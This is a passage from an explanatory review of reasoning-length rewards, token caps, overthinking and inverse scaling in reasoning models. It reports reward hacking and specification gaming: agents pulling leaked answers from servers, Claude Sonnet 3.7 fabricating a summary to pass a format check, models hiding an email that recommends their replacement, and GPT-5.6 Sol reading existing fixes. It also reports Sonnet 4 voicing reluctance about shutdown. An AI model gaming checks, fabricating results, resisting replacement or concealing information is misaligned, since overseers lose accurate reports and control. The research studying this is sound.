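| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| *Average* | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

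Training makes the responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

ThinkPrune scores a response 0 if it runs past a token cap, even if the answer is correct. Correct answers within the cap all score the same, so the model has no reason to be any briefer. If every response to a hard question runs past the cap, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. Hou and colleagues therefore lowered the cap in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. Across four mathematics tests, the average response from a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, while its accuracy went from 56.8% to 57.4%. The larger QwQ-32B went from 8,763 tokens to 4,494 and lost 3.2 points of accuracy. The trained models still exceeded the cap when given more room at test time, and the small model averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME problems.

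Training a model under a token cap may make extra tokens less useful later. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that training under a fixed budget improved accuracy within that budget but reduced the gains from allowing more tokens. Adding "Wait" made the trained model write more but didn't restore those gains. Someone who raises the limit on such a model may therefore pay for more tokens with little improvement in accuracy.

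L1 rewards padding. In the table, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would earn another 0.3 if the model stretched it to 2,000, even if the extra tokens added nothing useful. The wrong answer's reward would also rise, from −0.3 to 0. The method controls length closely on mathematics, the kind of problem used in training, where average lengths were within about 3% of the target, but they were 20–40% off on other subjects. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, Aggarwal and Welleck's models, which had learned to plan for a small budget, were also 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than a similar model interrupted by budget forcing.

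L1-Max removes the reason to pad, because the shortest correct answer gets the highest reward and a wrong answer gets 0 at any length. The Korean company NAVER combined the two versions in a full-scale model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) says the model was trained for about 300 steps with the exact target, to learn to control its length, and then for about 100 with the maximum, to shorten its reasoning where possible. Its budgets ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

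The group-relative reward keeps pushing the model towards shorter responses, however short they already are. If a model's only two responses were correct answers of 500 and 600 tokens, they would earn 1.5 and 0.5, the same gap as between the correct answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens in the table. The correct 3,000-token answer in the table earns less than the average reward of 0.75, so training makes it less likely. If the model used the extra tokens for a careful check, training discourages the check too. Wrong answers lose reward only when they are long, which teaches the model to give up quickly on problems it can't solve, as a rational agent would.

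A developer can also penalize long reasoning less on hard questions. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes multiplying the length penalty for correct responses by *s*<sup>γ</sup>, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed and γ is a constant. With γ = 1, the penalty is a quarter as large for a question the model solves in one attempt out of four as for one it always solves.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps

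None of these rewards measures how much the reasoning contributed to the answer. A model that knew the answer immediately and then reasoned for 1,000 tokens scores the same as one that needed all 1,000. De Sabbata and colleagues built a reward around this difference, in a method they call Rational Metareasoning:

reward = log P(right answer | question and chain of thought) − log P(right answer | question) − γ × tokens in the chain

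The probabilities come from the model itself, so no separate model has to judge the reasoning. If a chain of thought raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the first two terms come to 1.39. If it raises the probability from 90% to 95%, they come to only 0.05, which is less than the penalty for a long chain.

The formula resembles the value of computation but differs in two ways. It scores a finished chain using the known right answer, whereas an agent has to choose each step before seeing its result. It also uses logarithms, so the reward depends on the ratio between the probabilities. Raising the probability from 1% to 4% therefore gives the same reward, 1.39, as raising it from 20% to 80%, although at 4% the model will still almost certainly be wrong. If a right answer is worth 1, the expected gains are 0.03 and 0.60. The reward can therefore favour reasoning on nearly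 hopeless problems, where a rational agent would give up.

De Sabbata and colleagues trained two Llama models that had not been trained to follow instructions. For each question, the model wrote four chains of thought. The researchers kept those with above-average rewards, trained the original model on them and repeated the process for five rounds. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The researchers mainly compared their method with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its successful chains whatever their length.

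| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Rational Metareasoning | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Examples in the prompt | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Rational Metareasoning | 63.5% | 146 |

The method used 23% fewer tokens than STaR on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger one. The margins of error on accuracy overlap, so the safest reading is that it saved tokens without reducing accuracy. On a general-knowledge test that wasn't part of the training, it used 36% fewer tokens on the smaller model and 28% fewer on the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy on that test rose from 27.0% to 29.5% and the larger one's fell from 40.2% to 36.4%, again with overlapping margins.

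A model can save tokens by reasoning less about every question or only about easy ones. A question counted as easy if the model could answer it without reasoning. With the new reward, the smaller model's reasoning was 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% under STaR. For the larger model the difference was 36% under both methods, so the new reward shortened its reasoning without making it more selective. Both were small models from 2024 that wrote under 300 tokens per answer, far fewer than the tens of thousands some models write.

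### What the rewards leave out

The rewards for reasoning models described here all combine a measure of success with an incentive to control length. None of them gives a model credit for telling its user that it is unsure or that it skipped part of the work.

If the model in the earlier table had used the same 1,000 tokens but ended with "I don't know" instead of a wrong answer, it would have scored the same under every reward (0, −0.3, 0 and 0). Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward, because a guess may be right.

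An admission can also reduce the reward. Suppose the model added 50 tokens to the correct 2,000-token response, before the answer, to say that it had not checked one step. ThinkPrune would cut off the answer, and the reward would drop from 1 to 0. The reward would fall by 0.015 under L1 or L1-Max and by 0.025 under the group-relative reward. Under L1, a response well short of its target would gain 0.015 from the same admission, but it would gain just as much from 50 tokens of filler. DeepSeek's formula counts only reasoning tokens, so an admission in the final answer would not change the reward.

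Rewarding a model for using fewer tokens can favor responses that skip work. Suppose the training reward for the earlier date-function repair checks only the one failing test. Returning 29 for the tested dates takes 1,000 tokens, while a proper repair followed by all the project's tests takes 3,000. Both pass that test, so both count as correct. With the other responses unchanged, the fake repair earns 1 under ThinkPrune and the proper one earns 0. Under the group-relative reward, they earn 1.5 and 0.5. L1 gives both 0.7 because they miss the target by the same amount.

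DeepSeek reports that its agents frequently tried to game the success measure (reward hacking) during training, in some cases by obtaining leaked answers from servers that hold copies of software packages. The company responded by restricting what the agents could reach. An alternative is to score the reasoning itself, but according to Raschka, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 tried to use the intermediate reasoning in training and found that it didn't help.

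Graves's networks did have some incentive to express uncertainty, because they gave their answers as probabilities and his measure of error penalized a confident mistake more than a less confident one. A reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one treats both mistakes the same.

Developers can reward honesty with a separate term or in another stage of training, but a length penalty then competes with that reward.

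## How reasoning length follows difficulty, and when more of it hurts

A rational agent penalized for each token it used would think longest about problems of middling difficulty and give up early on hopeless ones. Training that doesn't penalize token use, as with DeepSeek-R1, gives a model less incentive to do either, although the model may still learn sensible habits. Researchers have looked for such habits by making problems larger and checking whether models change their methods, and by comparing how long models and people spend on the same problems.

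### Changing methods as a problem grows

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models a puzzle they call the variable attribution task. It is like working out which two switches in a row control a lamp. The model is given the rule that connects the two switches to the lamp, for example that the lamp is on only when both are on. It also gets a record of several trials, each listing the position of every switch and whether the lamp was on.

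One way to solve this is to check each pair of switches in turn against the trials. Another is to go through the trials one at a time and cross out every pair that a trial rules out. Three switches make 3 pairs, and sixteen make 120. In the worst case, both methods need a similar number of operations, but checking pairs requires remembering only one pair at a time, while elimination requires keeping a list of all the pairs not yet ruled out.

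The researchers built 3,000 puzzles with 3 to 16 variables and ten logical rules. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, and two related models without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct. Another language model read the responses and classified the method used in each. It was 86% accurate on 100 responses that people had labelled.

With few variables the models mostly tried pairs, and as the number of variables grew they moved towards elimination. The exceptions were exclusive-or (XOR), where the lamp is on when exactly one of the two switches is on, and its opposite, XNOR. On these, the DeepSeek models moved only moderately towards elimination, and the Qwen models almost never used it.

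Hu and colleagues attribute the exception to how little a single trial can rule out under XOR. Suppose 8 of 16 switches are on and the lamp is lit. If the rule is "both on", the model can cross out the 8 switches that are off, which leaves 28 of the 120 pairs. Under XOR, every pair with one switch on and one off is still possible, so 64 pairs remain and the model can't cross out any single switch. Trying pairs one by one may take less work than keeping a list of what is still possible.

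The responses grew longer in proportion to the number of variables and trials, and were longest for XOR and XNOR. The reasoning models stayed almost perfectly accurate on every rule. The other two models became less accurate on XOR and XNOR as the puzzles grew, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers allowed only a direct answer.

Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges even when nobody rewards a model for saving computation, which goes further than their evidence. They set no penalty for using tokens and did not measure how much computation each method took, so their theory can't be used to predict when a model should switch methods. In the XOR example, an unlit lamp under the "both on" rule leaves 92 pairs, but averaged over lit and unlit trials, about 77 pairs remain under that rule and about 60 under XOR. Since XOR trials rule out more pairs on average, the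 explanation has to rest on the computation needed to keep the list, which they did not measure.

The models may also use elimination on large puzzles because it gives more right answers, or because people who write about logic puzzles use it. Neither explanation involves saving effort. The experiment does show that models adapt their methods to the size and structure of a problem. To show that they also weigh the cost of tokens, researchers would have to charge for tokens and see whether the switching point moves.

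### Do models think longest where people do?

Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. The published version covered seven kinds of problem, up from four in an early version. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they timed people's responses but counted the models' reasoning tokens, because a model's running time depends heavily on its hardware. Arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and problems from the ARC challenge took the most. In an ARC problem, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

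Within each kind of problem, DeepSeek-R1's token counts had an average correlation of 0.57 with human response times, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Across the averages for the seven kinds, the correlation was 0.97, but that figure comes from only seven data points. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations within tasks ranging from 0.34 to 0.89 and extends the comparison to content moderation dilemmas.

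Longer questions take longer to read, which could make human response times correlate with model token counts for reasons unrelated to reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this on puzzles that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Question length correlated strongly with people's response times, at 0.67. But after the researchers controlled for question length, the token counts of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from 2025, still correlated with human times.

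Vankov and colleagues (2026) also objected that the length of a chain of thought may be a verbal habit from training rather than a sign of how much computation a problem needs. Changing the effort setting on gpt-oss-120b barely affected its accuracy on five of six tasks, and the model wrote lengthy reasoning even for 2 + 2. Another critic, Dujmović, compared people and models to a bird and a car, arguing that similar performance does not imply a similar mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming that the same things make problems demanding for people and models, not that both solve them the same way.

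Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested whether the match holds when effort changes. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven tasks, leaving out ARC. Across tasks, the correlation with human times was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. The correlation within tasks also hardly changed.

The setting hardly changed the reasoning either. On arithmetic, the model used about the same number of reasoning tokens on average at high effort as at low effort. The setting had a larger effect on tasks with longer reasoning, but even there the change was small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, while training has already fixed how the model divides its tokens among problems. The small effect weakens their main result, because it provides little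 evidence about what happens when reasoning length changes. Their conclusion also may not apply to other models. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, quadrupling the effort number at least doubled the length of responses to reasoning problems.

Their analysis of arithmetic is better evidence against the objection. They compared sums with two numbers and three, one digit and two, and carrying and no carrying, as well as addition and subtraction. Models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying clearly slowed people down when sums were written in numerals but not when they were written in words, and gpt-oss-120b's token counts followed the same pattern. A fixed habit of wordiness would not produce differences this fine, though a model may still waste tokens on sums as easy as 2 + 2.

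### Persisting with attempts that fail

A correlation with human times can't show whether a model stops at a sensible point. Two solvers could find the same problems hard, but one might give up on the hopeless ones while the other kept going. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, separated these possibilities by reanalysing de Varda's data, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem rather than easy problems with hard ones.

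The main test used the coloured-grid puzzles, with 4,091 human attempts at 400 puzzles. People's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones at the same puzzle. Some people who failed had stopped early. Among wrong human attempts, the fastest quarter made a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter made 79. The models' failed attempts, by contrast, had longer chains of thought than their successful ones. They also contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm", even after Wang allowed for their length.

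Estimates for a set of intuitive reasoning problems were in the same direction. The results for relational reasoning were less clear. Each model made only five to eight errors, and whether its successful attempts were longer or shorter than its failed ones depended on Wang's choice of statistical comparison.

This persistence doesn't necessarily contradict the theory. If training doesn't penalize using more tokens, it makes sense to continue as long as there is any chance of success.

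The data also don't show why failed attempts run long. Each model tried each problem only once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same problem. A problem that is easy for one model may be very hard for another, which then writes more and still fails. Researchers would need many attempts by the same model at the same problem to separate misplaced persistence from difficulty. All six reasoning models are open models from 2025.

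### What a tight cap does to accuracy

In Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, six models answered problems from four sets of competition mathematics with room for 256,000 tokens, far more than they needed. The researchers then worked out what each model would have scored under smaller caps, by marking every response that ran past the cap as wrong. Here are three of the models:

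| Model | Average tokens without a tight cap | Accuracy without a tight cap | 32K cap | 16K cap | 8K cap | 2K cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,844 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 90.4% | 73.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 8,619 | 89.4% | 88.0% | 77.3% | 60.2% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 18,099 | 92.2% | 80.0% | 55.9% | 38.5% | 7.8% |

Qwen 3.6 Plus had the highest accuracy without a token cap and the lowest under every cap. Its reasoning was almost four times as long as Gemini's, which meant that far more of its responses reached the cap before giving an answer. Of the six models, Step-Flash had the lowest uncapped accuracy, at 87.3%, but the highest under the 2K cap, at 40.9%, because it wrote relatively short responses to the easier problems. Caps reduced accuracy most on hard problems, and with 1,000 tokens, all six models scored zero on AIME.

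Under this scoring method, a larger cap never turns a right answer into a wrong one, so these curves can't fall as the cap grows and can't show harm from long reasoning. They also don't show how a model would behave if it were told the cap and could plan for it.

Zeng and colleagues also tested a hard limit on tokens. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 62.4% with up to 8,192 tokens and 31.9% with up to 2,048, and 93.3% of its responses reached the smaller limit. Two versions they trained to reason briefly scored 61.0% and 62.3% using about 2,000 tokens on average. The comparison slightly favors the trained versions, because they could still use up to 8,192 tokens on a problem that needed them, but it shows that most of the tokens the original model used were unnecessary for its accuracy.

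The effect of a cap depends heavily on what happens to unfinished reasoning. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), researchers ended a model's reasoning at a set point and made it answer. Accuracy on two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH-500, stayed flat as the budget rose from 256 tokens, the smallest tested. Zeng's six models scored between 18% and 65% on MATH-500 under a cap of 2,048 tokens. The tests used different models, but the method probably explains much of the difference in scores. A model that has to stop thinking can still state an answer it has already reached, and it may work through some steps in the answer itself. A response that Zeng's method marks as late gets no credit, even if its reasoning reached the right answer early on.

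Forcing a model to answer early does not always improve its accuracy. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 had 17% accuracy when cut off at half its usual token budget, compared with 53% when it used no explicit reasoning. A Grok model in the same experiments kept 80–90% accuracy with 30% of its usual tokens.

Model rankings under a low token cap may be a poor measure of how well models reason. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), Qwen-3 32B had not finished answering 59.7% of a set of advanced science questions at 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Scoring only the finished answers doesn't solve this, because the questions a model finishes tend to be ones it finds easy.

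Raising the token cap does almost nothing once nearly all responses fit within it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that going from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. But in another test, going from 1,024 to 4,096 improved none of 1,319 answers and made one worse, and the model used only 2.9 more tokens on average.

### Thinking too little and too much

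Underthinking means stopping while another step would still be worth the compute. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gives an unusually clear case because it measures both the benefit and the compute in money. Small models chose an auction bid from a menu. With seven options, four of the models typically needed 544 to 840 tokens to evaluate every option once, so a cap below that left some options unexamined. When the models could choose when to stop, up to 4,096 tokens, they used a median of 980 to 1,390 and recovered 99–100% of what they had been losing. The extra tokens cost about one cent or less per decision, while the best bid was worth at least $1.75 in expected profit in every scenario.

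"Overthinking" can mean either that a model keeps reasoning after it has the right answer, which wastes tokens, or that it reasons its way from a right answer to a wrong one. The first kind is common. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 often checks its work several times after reaching the correct answer.

When output length is capped, wasted tokens can lead to a wrong answer. One AIME problem in Zeng's tests asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The expression factors into (3*x* + 2*y*)(4*x* − 3*y*). One factor is zero for 67 pairs and the other for 51, with one pair in common, so the answer is 117. A version of Qwen3-8B trained for brevity needed 1,897 tokens. The original model found the same solution, then rechecked its cases and counts until it reached the cap of 8,192 tokens, which cut its response off at "answer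 is 11".

Checking can be useful or wasteful, even within one response. In a response that Zeng and colleagues analyzed, the model wrote "Wait" at the 54th token and corrected its misreading of the question. It wrote "Wait" again at the 1,273rd token and used about 700 more tokens rechecking a step it had already confirmed. Removing every "Wait" would have removed the useful correction too.

In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), researchers cut off models' reasoning at set points between 0 and 28,000 tokens, then had them write the program. For most models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off. Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters did better when stopped at a well-chosen point than when they reasoned freely. Reasoning and answer shared a limit of 32,000 tokens, so a model that never stopped reasoning had no room left for its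 program. On certain tasks, some models became less accurate the more they reasoned.

### Inverse scaling

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks designed to show when longer reasoning makes answers worse. They tested nine reasoning models, all from 2025 or shortly before: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

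"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, the prompt asked for more or less thinking, with token budgets for Claude and open models and effort settings for OpenAI's. In the natural setup, the prompt didn't mention length, and five responses to each question were ranked from shortest to longest. The controlled setup is better evidence of whether longer reasoning causes mistakes, because when the longest natural response is wrong, the length may have caused the mistake, or the model may have written more because it was already stuck.

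**Counting with distractions.** A typical question mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. All the models were almost perfect with little or no reasoning. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer in the controlled setup, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. When the distractions were snippets of Python code, it fell to about 80%. o3's accuracy was stable with the probability statements and improved with the code. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only in the natural setup.

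In their chains of thought, the models identified the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details. They tried to use everything in the prompt, which works well on most exam questions.

The researchers also disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. In one, two people in a room probably share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are, which is 1. Models recognised the birthday paradox and began to apply its mathematics. o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

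**Predicting grades.** Models predicted the grades of 500 students from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study hours were by far the best predictor in the real data, with a correlation of 0.73. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study hours. With longer reasoning, they shifted towards sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little, and became less accurate. Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, but Qwen3-32B improved and several models showed no clear trend. Showing the models 8 or 16 students with their real grades largely removed the problem.

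In 200 logic grid puzzles of the "who lives in the middle house" type, models had to keep track of many clues at once. Solving even the largest puzzles directly would take only about 6,400 tokens, well within the 16,000-token reasoning limit. In the natural setup, the longest responses from Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were less accurate than the shortest. The models worked through the clues in order in short responses, but in long ones they tried every possible arrangement and kept doubting their earlier deductions.

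The controlled results for these puzzles were more mixed. Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as reasoning grew, while o3's improved on the largest grids, which had no distracting clues. Some of the decline in the natural setup may therefore come from models writing more on puzzles they were already likely to get wrong.

Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant information. It did reduce accuracy on tasks designed to produce that effect, so long reasoning can be harmful, but these results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

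### One model's statements about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also tested models on 15 sets of questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety. One set covers how a model feels about its own shutdown. In one example, the user has built a better assistant and decided to unplug this one, and the model chooses whether or not it is okay with that.

With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the accepting answer less often (47%, down from 60%), o3 chose it slightly more often (76%, up from 72%), and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 71–72%. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to write that it has no sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it wrote in one case of "a subtle reluctance about potential termination". It often added that it could not tell whether such a preference was real or simulated.

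This is weak evidence that long reasoning makes models want to survive. The questions test what a model writes when asked about its feelings, not what it does when someone tries to shut it down. Most trends across the 15 sets were flat or noisy, and the researchers analysed this set because it showed a clear pattern. With nine models and 15 sets, a few clear-looking trends could appear by chance. The longer answers may also be no less honest than the short denials. Still, the result shows that a safety test run only at low effort can miss answers that the same model gives at high effort.

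### How extra steps add errors

In the theory of rational computation, more thinking can waste tokens but doesn't make decisions worse on average, because an agent that updates its beliefs correctly can ignore a computation that turned out to be useless. A drop in accuracy with longer reasoning therefore points to misleading reasoning rather than a poor choice of when to stop. The model gives weight to whatever it has written, even if it's irrelevant.

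A calculation shows why the harm appears mainly on easy questions. Suppose each further round of checking has a 20% chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 4% chance of making a right answer wrong.

| Rounds of checking | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 94.5% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 52.5% |
| Many | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The same habit of revising answers helps on the hard question but hurts on the easy one, where most answers are already right and a revision is more likely to spoil a right answer than correct a wrong one. In real models, the rates of correcting and spoiling answers vary from question to question. An irrelevant probability statement makes a model more likely to spoil a right answer, while a worked example, as in the grades task, makes this less likely.

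### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the Claude and OpenAI models in the inverse scaling experiments, but more recent results on different tasks still show that more reasoning can help one model and hurt another. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed models seven pictures from inside a simulated apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin with a hanging pendulum, and asked which hidden controls someone had operated outside at each of six steps. On 200 of these questions, changing the effort setting from low to high raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

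Greater effort did not help even GPT-6.1 Sol on every task. Its score rose from 4 to 10 out of 10 on a driven pendulum, but fell from 7 to 5 on a device that shows stress in transparent material, a drop small enough to be chance. Lin and colleagues suggest that with greater effort, a model may attend to more details in a picture without necessarily interpreting them correctly. That would resemble the distraction in the counting task.

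*APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested five models, among them Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as agents on longer professional accounting tasks, with $1, $5, $10 or $50 worth of tokens per task. Scores rose with the budget, most of all for models whose tokens were expensive, since $1 bought very few of them. At $50, the agents used 64.7% of the allowance on average. Within any one budget, models did not score higher on the tasks where they used more tokens. The extra tokens may still have helped, because a model may use more of them on tasks it finds harder.

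## Shortcuts and gaming of tests at low and high effort

A model that scores higher with a larger token budget may be solving more tasks or finding more ways to pass without solving them. A model with few tokens can be pushed towards faking a solution quickly, whereas one with many has enough to look for a flaw in the test. The effect of a budget therefore depends partly on how many tokens each kind of gaming takes.

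### Fabrication, honest work and exploits

In a toy example with invented numbers, an agent has to produce a result that an automatic test will accept. Passing adds 1 to the agent's score, and every 1,000 tokens it uses subtracts 0.01. The agent can make up a plausible result, do the work honestly, or look for a flaw in the test and exploit it.

| Strategy | Tokens | Chance of passing | Token cost | Net value |
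|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 1,000 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Honest work | 10,000 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Exploit | 14,000 | 90% | 0.14 | 0.76 |

With a cap of 5,000 tokens, the agent fabricates a result because it has no room to do anything else. With a cap of 12,000, it does the work honestly, because that is worth about twice as much as fabricating. Without a cap, it uses the exploit. The reward for each option is the same in all three cases. A researcher who compared the two caps would conclude that more computation makes the agent honest. One who compared the 12,000-token cap with no cap would conclude that more computation makes it cheat.

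A penalty per token has a different effect. Honest work beats fabrication only if the penalty is below about 0.033 per 1,000 tokens, but at that level the exploit beats both. As the penalty rises, the agent keeps using the exploit until the penalty reaches about 0.054 per 1,000 tokens, then switches to fabrication. No penalty makes honest work the best choice. Most length penalties in training work this way, so a heavier one could replace one kind of gaming with another.

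This assumes that the exploit takes more tokens than honest work. If it took 3,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it would be the best choice under either cap or with no cap.

Now suppose the agent earns 0.3 for admitting that it could not do the task, and that the admission takes 1,000 tokens. Admitting failure is then worth 0.29, so an agent with a 5,000-token cap stops fabricating. Without a cap, the exploit is still the better choice, at 0.76, unless someone catches exploits. If the test's owner catches 40% of them and scores them 0, the exploit is worth 0.40, the same as honest work without the reward for admissions. With that reward, an honest agent that can tell when its attempt has failed collects 0.3 in half of all cases. This raises the value of honest work to about 0.55, so the owner needs to catch only about a quarter of exploits.

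### Eight chances to game a test

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want.

| Setting | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a feedback link from a hostile customer more often than from a friendly one |
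| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Easy programming | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Hard programming | The same, on harder problems |
| Multiple choice: score | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
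| Multiple choice: action | Picking a bad action that the prompt links to a high reward |

In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles and found that one file was empty. It read the checking program, which tested only the format of each answer, and then wrote a summary of an article that didn't exist. This is the same kind of fabrication as in the toy case, because it took very little work and passed the check.

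The researchers ran six models at low and high effort, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2025. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high meant 16,000. The other models used their developers' own low and high settings.

Averaged over the eight settings, all six models gamed the tests more often at high effort than at low effort. The effect was largest for OpenAI's models, and the low-effort and high-effort error bars overlapped for three models. Six independent models would all move in the same direction by chance about once in 32 experiments, but these models were not independent because they faced the same eight settings.

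The averages also hide large differences between settings. Every model gamed at least one setting less at high effort. With more reasoning, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. A different choice of settings could therefore have changed the averages, and the error bars don't cover that uncertainty because they reflect only the number of runs.

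With no reasoning at all, both Claude models had their highest gaming rate or tied for it. Before running the experiment, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had written that reasoning might reduce gaming by giving a model a chance to reconsider a first impulse, or increase it by helping the model plan. The Claude results fit a mixture of the two, in which a little reasoning suppresses the impulse and more reasoning leads to some planned gaming. In the toy case, too, gaming occurs at the lowest and highest effort, with honest work in between. However, the Claude models' gaming rates rose only slightly from low to high effort, so the evidence that more reasoning increases gaming is weak in these models.

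The design probably understates what a large budget can do. The researchers chose exploits that require little skill so that they could compare weak models with strong ones. In the multiple-choice settings, the prompt identifies the answer that will score well, so a model doesn't need 16,000 tokens to find it.

### Reinforcement learning has a larger effect

The same study found that training had a much larger effect. The researchers compared four pairs of open models, each consisting of an original model and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. In three pairs, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the original model had no reasoning training. In the fourth, two versions of OLMo 3, the original had already learned from examples of written reasoning.

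The trained model gamed the tests more often in every pair. The increase ranged from 32% for OLMo to 170%, and was 56% for DeepSeek. Averaged across models, gaming rose by 301% in the three coding settings, which include data entry, and by 43% in the other five.

Reinforcement learning also makes models reason at greater length, but longer reasoning probably doesn't explain most of the increase, because changing the effort setting on an already trained model had only a weak effect. Training may have rewarded similar tricks on programming problems, or it may have taught a general habit of looking for whatever scores well. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the commercial models' training tasks.

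Some of the increase in gaming after reinforcement learning reflects greater ability, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more willing to cheat. Before this training, they often struggled to make progress in the data-entry setting, and a model has to be able to work with the files before it can fake an entry in them.

Letting the models give up on a task reduced gaming in some cases, as the reward for admitting failure does in the toy case. When the researchers told models in the data-entry setting to skip any task they could not solve, gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. A similar option worked less well on the programming problems. Across the three settings with impossible tasks, it greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's models and Grok 4 but left the other models' rates unchanged or slightly higher.

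Telling models not to use a particular exploit reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The instruction nearly eliminated invalid sales but had a smaller effect on the programming problems. Developers can only give such an instruction for exploits that someone has already thought of.

### More checking and more copying

Sun and colleagues studied newer models on longer tasks, which give an agent more chances to find a shortcut by itself. The agents attempted 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, once at each effort setting.

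The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the existing fix far more often at xhigh effort than at low effort. They then deleted the old project history from the repair tasks and blocked most internet access. Sol still tried to look up answers online on 4 tasks at low effort and 30 at xhigh, but every attempt failed.

It also removed much of the apparent benefit of high effort. For the seven models with a low setting, the table shows the share of repairs that passed at that setting and at the highest setting tested.

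| Model | Original: low | Original: highest | Leak removed: low | Leak removed: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6% | 84.1% | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8% | 72.7% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 77.3% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% | 79.5% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| Inkling | 18.2% | 65.9% | 25.0% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% | 93.2% | 54.5% | 70.5% |
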